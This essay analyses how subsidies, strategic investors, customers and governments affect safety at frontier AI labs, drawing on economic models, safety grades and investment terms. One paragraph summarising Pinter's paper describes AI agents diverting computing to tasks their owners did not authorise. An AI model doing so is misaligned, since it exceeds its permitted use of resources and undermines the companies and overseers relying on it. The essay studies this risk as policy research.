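Technology giants often support a lab with discounts or credits for computing, and Chinese state investors sometimes help start-ups to obtain it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what cheaper computing does to safety. In their model, each developer buys computing and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

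performance p = B × X_p^β

safety s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding one. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with more computing. A positive θ means that more capable systems are harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If a disaster happens, no one gets the prize and everyone may suffer further losses.

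If the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely only when θ is below α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the limit is 1, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles its computing for both safety and capability. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 91.5%. If θ is 1.5, it falls to about 88%, because the extra capability creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

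Nobody knows the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite one study in which language models trained to be both helpful and harmless improved with size at a similar rate to models trained only to be helpful. This is mildly encouraging, but the models were far weaker than those of 2026, and giving harmless answers is a small part of safety.

In this model, developers can already buy as much computing as they want at the going price, so only a lower price, not a gift of cash, would change their choices. Anthropic was close to this position after its share sale, when it had more willing investors than it needed. A few billion dollars more from a sovereign fund would probably not have changed how carefully it tested its models, but a discount on every extra chip might have. For a start-up that cannot raise enough money, cash and cheaper computing have much more similar effects.

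### Which lab should get the money?

Jensen and colleagues also model a funder that subsidises one developer. A very large subsidy makes disaster extremely unlikely, because the other developers can hardly compete and the favoured one no longer has to hurry. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely unless θ is fairly low. The finding about very large subsidies assumes that the favoured developer wants only to win. A developer that valued more capable AI for its own sake might keep hurrying even without serious competition.

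No strategic investor has given one lab anything like that advantage. Even the $26 billion that seven technology companies paid for Anthropic shares in November was less than OpenAI spent in 2025, and some of the seven also fund Anthropic's competitors. Strategic money in 2026 is therefore closer to the smaller subsidies, which can make matters worse.

The effect of an ordinary-sized subsidy depends on whether it goes to the leader or the laggard. Jensen and colleagues model two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and halve the price of computing for one of them. When θ is fairly high, subsidising the leader is safer, because a wider lead takes some pressure off it, while subsidising the laggard narrows the gap and encourages both to cut corners on safety. When θ is higher still, it is safest to subsidise neither. When θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidising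 the laggard can be safer, because a laggard that falls too far behind neglects safety.

Most national champions outside the United States trail the leading developers, so supporting them is the riskier choice if capable systems are much harder to make safe. This concern applies more to a subsidy that would bring a Chinese developer level with the leaders than to support for Mistral, which is probably too far behind to worry them.

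Subsidising the lab that cares most about safety does not reliably reduce the risk of disaster. If one developer thinks safety is hard to achieve and the other thinks it is very easy, it is better to subsidise the first, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. When their views are closer, the subsidy can backfire, because the careless developer responds to a stronger rival by cutting safety further, and the careful one may not be able to make up for it. In some cases where the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the careless one is safer because it then feels less pressure.

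Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer at many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. They mostly studied two developers, neither of which could leave. Their work is good evidence that money for a responsible lab can have bad side effects, but not that it usually does.

Giving money only for safety may not solve the problem, because a lab that already planned to spend $1 billion on safety could use the investor's $1 billion instead and move its own money to faster development. To add $1 billion of safety spending, the investor would have to insist on a total of $2 billion and be able to check it. Even a real increase may reduce the risk less than one would hope. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

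*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds a related problem among companies that use AI agents. The agents may divert computing from useful work to tasks their owners did not authorise, which raises the risk of a loss to everyone. When all companies pay more to check their agents, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable. This gives the agents more reason to divert computing, which partly cancels the benefit of the checks. Moving some money from AI capacity to checking can work better than only spending more on checking. If the same holds for frontier developers, an investor who wants safer AI should ask a lab to give up some development in exchange for the investment.

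### What customers ask for

A developer that depends on revenue has to please its customers, so whether market pressure makes it more careful depends partly on what they want. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, distinguishes four ways to earn money from AI: selling to businesses, to consumers or to governments, and using it inside the developer's own company. Businesses and governments tend to be more cautious buyers. Consumers often can't judge how safe a product is, and much of the harm may fall on people other than the buyer. When a developer uses AI internally, outsiders may not see the risks.

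By this reasoning, Anthropic faces more pressure from customers than Meta. Anthropic sells much of its AI to businesses through cloud marketplaces, while Meta earns most of its AI income indirectly, by improving its advertising. Meta's lab also depends on a parent company whose founder controls most of the shareholder votes. If the lab neglected safety in a model used only inside Meta, customers and outside shareholders would find it hard to object.

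But a business customer mainly wants protection from harm to itself. A bank will avoid a model that leaks its data or invents figures, and may pay extra for a better one, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger design a weapon. Market discipline should therefore improve reliability more than it reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Strategic money that weakens this discipline may reduce reliability more than it raises that risk.

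Governments aren't always cautious customers. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense threatened to stop using Anthropic's models unless the company dropped its limits on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply chain risk. A ministry may want a model that works reliably for its staff and still object to restrictions on how they use it.

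In April 2026, two months after raising $30 billion, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because the model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown security flaws in other companies' software. This fits the idea that easier money makes developers more careful, since a developer that needed the sales to survive might have released the model. But the decision may also have helped Anthropic's reputation with cautious business customers, so it is equally consistent with market discipline.

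### Safety grades and sources of money

If funding strongly affected safety, labs with similar backers should behave alike. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, asks outside experts to grade developers on their safety practices. The table compares its December 2025 grades with each developer's main funding sources at the time.

| Developer | Main sources of money | Grade |
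|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private investors, Amazon, Google, QIA | C+ |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, SoftBank, private investors, MGX | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Parent's profits | C |
| Meta | Parent's profits | D range |
| Alibaba | Parent's profits | D range |
| xAI | Private investors, Gulf funds, Nvidia | D range |
| Zhipu | Private and state investors, Tencent, Alibaba | D range |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | D range |

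Google and Meta pay for their labs mainly from advertising, and founders hold most of the votes at both parent companies, but their grades clearly differ. Anthropic and xAI shared some investors and also received different grades. DeepSeek had no outside investors and did no better than the Chinese developers that had them.

These comparisons make it unlikely that the source of money explains most of the differences, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. There are only eight developers, and they differ in nationality, age, products and the beliefs of their founders. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, so the company would probably have taken a different approach whoever its investors were. A good reputation for safety may also attract certain investors, in which case the grade would affect the funding. The graders also reward developers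 for publishing information, which Chinese companies do less often.

The labs differ even less in their written safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI have published frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they would respond. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish one. On 29 September, as Gan recounts, six companies including Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Companies with very different funding signed it, perhaps because breaking it would have few consequences.

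Following one lab through a change in its funding would be more informative. DeepSeek took its first outside money in June 2026, xAI became part of SpaceX, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. A researcher could compare how long each lab tested its models, and how often it delayed a release, before and after the change. The comparison would need to allow for the models becoming more capable, which gives a lab more to test regardless of its funding.

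### What investors have put in their contracts

The known terms of strategic investments mostly concern money, computing and control, such as the revenue targets Google can set for Anthropic or the listing deadlines in Chinese deals. DeepSeek gave most of its first outside investors no vote, so they could not have demanded safer practices at a shareholder meeting. There is no public record of a sovereign fund or technology giant requiring a frontier developer to pass a safety test as a condition of investment.

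A revenue target can work against safety. If a lab will lose billions of dollars in funding unless it meets a sales target by December, it has a strong reason not to delay a release until January. Strategic funding with such a condition puts much the same pressure on a lab as an impatient private investor does.

OpenAI's investors asked it to change its structure, which limited their profits and gave a non-profit board full control. Its $40 billion funding round of 2025 could have shrunk to $20 billion if the company had not turned its business into a more conventional for-profit by the end of the year. The safety conditions came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states and could have challenged the change. They let it go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI agreed to several terms. Under those terms, a safety committee of the non-profit can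 still stop the release of a model, and the directors of the business must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits when they decide on safety and security.

Microsoft once had a more direct role in safety at OpenAI, through a joint board the two companies set up to review new models before release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, revealed that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. An investor that also sells the lab's models has its own reasons to release them quickly, so it may be a poor choice to enforce the lab's precautions.

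Gulf funds also face a legal obstacle. To check a lab's safety tests, an investor would need technical information that isn't public, and a foreign investor with such access can face a US government review even if its stake is small. The rules that keep Gulf funds from influencing American labs for their own ends therefore make it harder for them to insist on safety. An independent auditor could check the tests and tell the fund only whether the lab had passed.

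### Would a government enforce its own conditions?

Public funders could ask for more than private ones, because they are supposed to care about harm to people who own no shares. CNAS recommends that the American government attach basic safety and security conditions when it approves AI infrastructure, and use its purchases to reward safe products. It also suggests making access to American technology depend on American security interests. The partnership between the United States and the UAE already covers the security of chips and models, mainly to prevent theft and misuse. None of the European or Chinese public investments described so far is known to include a condition on how a developer tests its models for catastrophic risks.

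The main objection to such conditions is that a government that wants a national champion won't enforce them. Suppose a government that values national capability at $3 billion is considering the funding round that costs $10 billion and is worth $8 billion financially. It threatens to refuse the money if the lab releases a model without an outside audit, and the lab releases one anyway. Refusing would now cost the government $1 billion of value, which it might accept to make its next threat believable. If it valued national capability at $10 billion, refusing would cost it $8 billion, and the lab could be fairly confident that it would still fund the round. The threat is therefore less believable the more the government wants a champion. CNAS similarly warns that a government could lose power over an AI company that becomes too big to fail.

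A smaller penalty would be more credible. The government could hold back $500 million of each round until an auditor had finished its work. The lab would survive without that money for a few months, so ministers could enforce the rule without losing their champion. They could also leave the decision to an independent body, as the EU does by having the European Commission judge state aid. But a small penalty wouldn't deter a lab that stood to gain more by breaking the rule. If releasing a model early would bring in $2 billion, a lab would give up $500 million to do it.

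A condition on one lab also puts that lab at a disadvantage, which a government racing another country may not accept. Applying the same condition to all the leading labs would avoid this disadvantage. UChicago Harris notes that companies may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

Investors who own shares in several labs are unusually well placed to ask them all to meet the same conditions. If Anthropic alone delayed its next model by three months, MGX might lose money on its Anthropic shares and gain some of it back on its OpenAI shares. If both labs delayed, neither would fall behind the other, and the main cost to MGX would be getting its profits three months later. Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet are in a similar position, although Nvidia would sell fewer chips if labs developed more slowly. None of these investors has publicly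 made such a demand, and a shareholder who persuades competitors to delay their products together may break antitrust law, whatever the motive. CNAS wants the government to explain when AI companies may cooperate on safety, and shareholders would need the same guidance.
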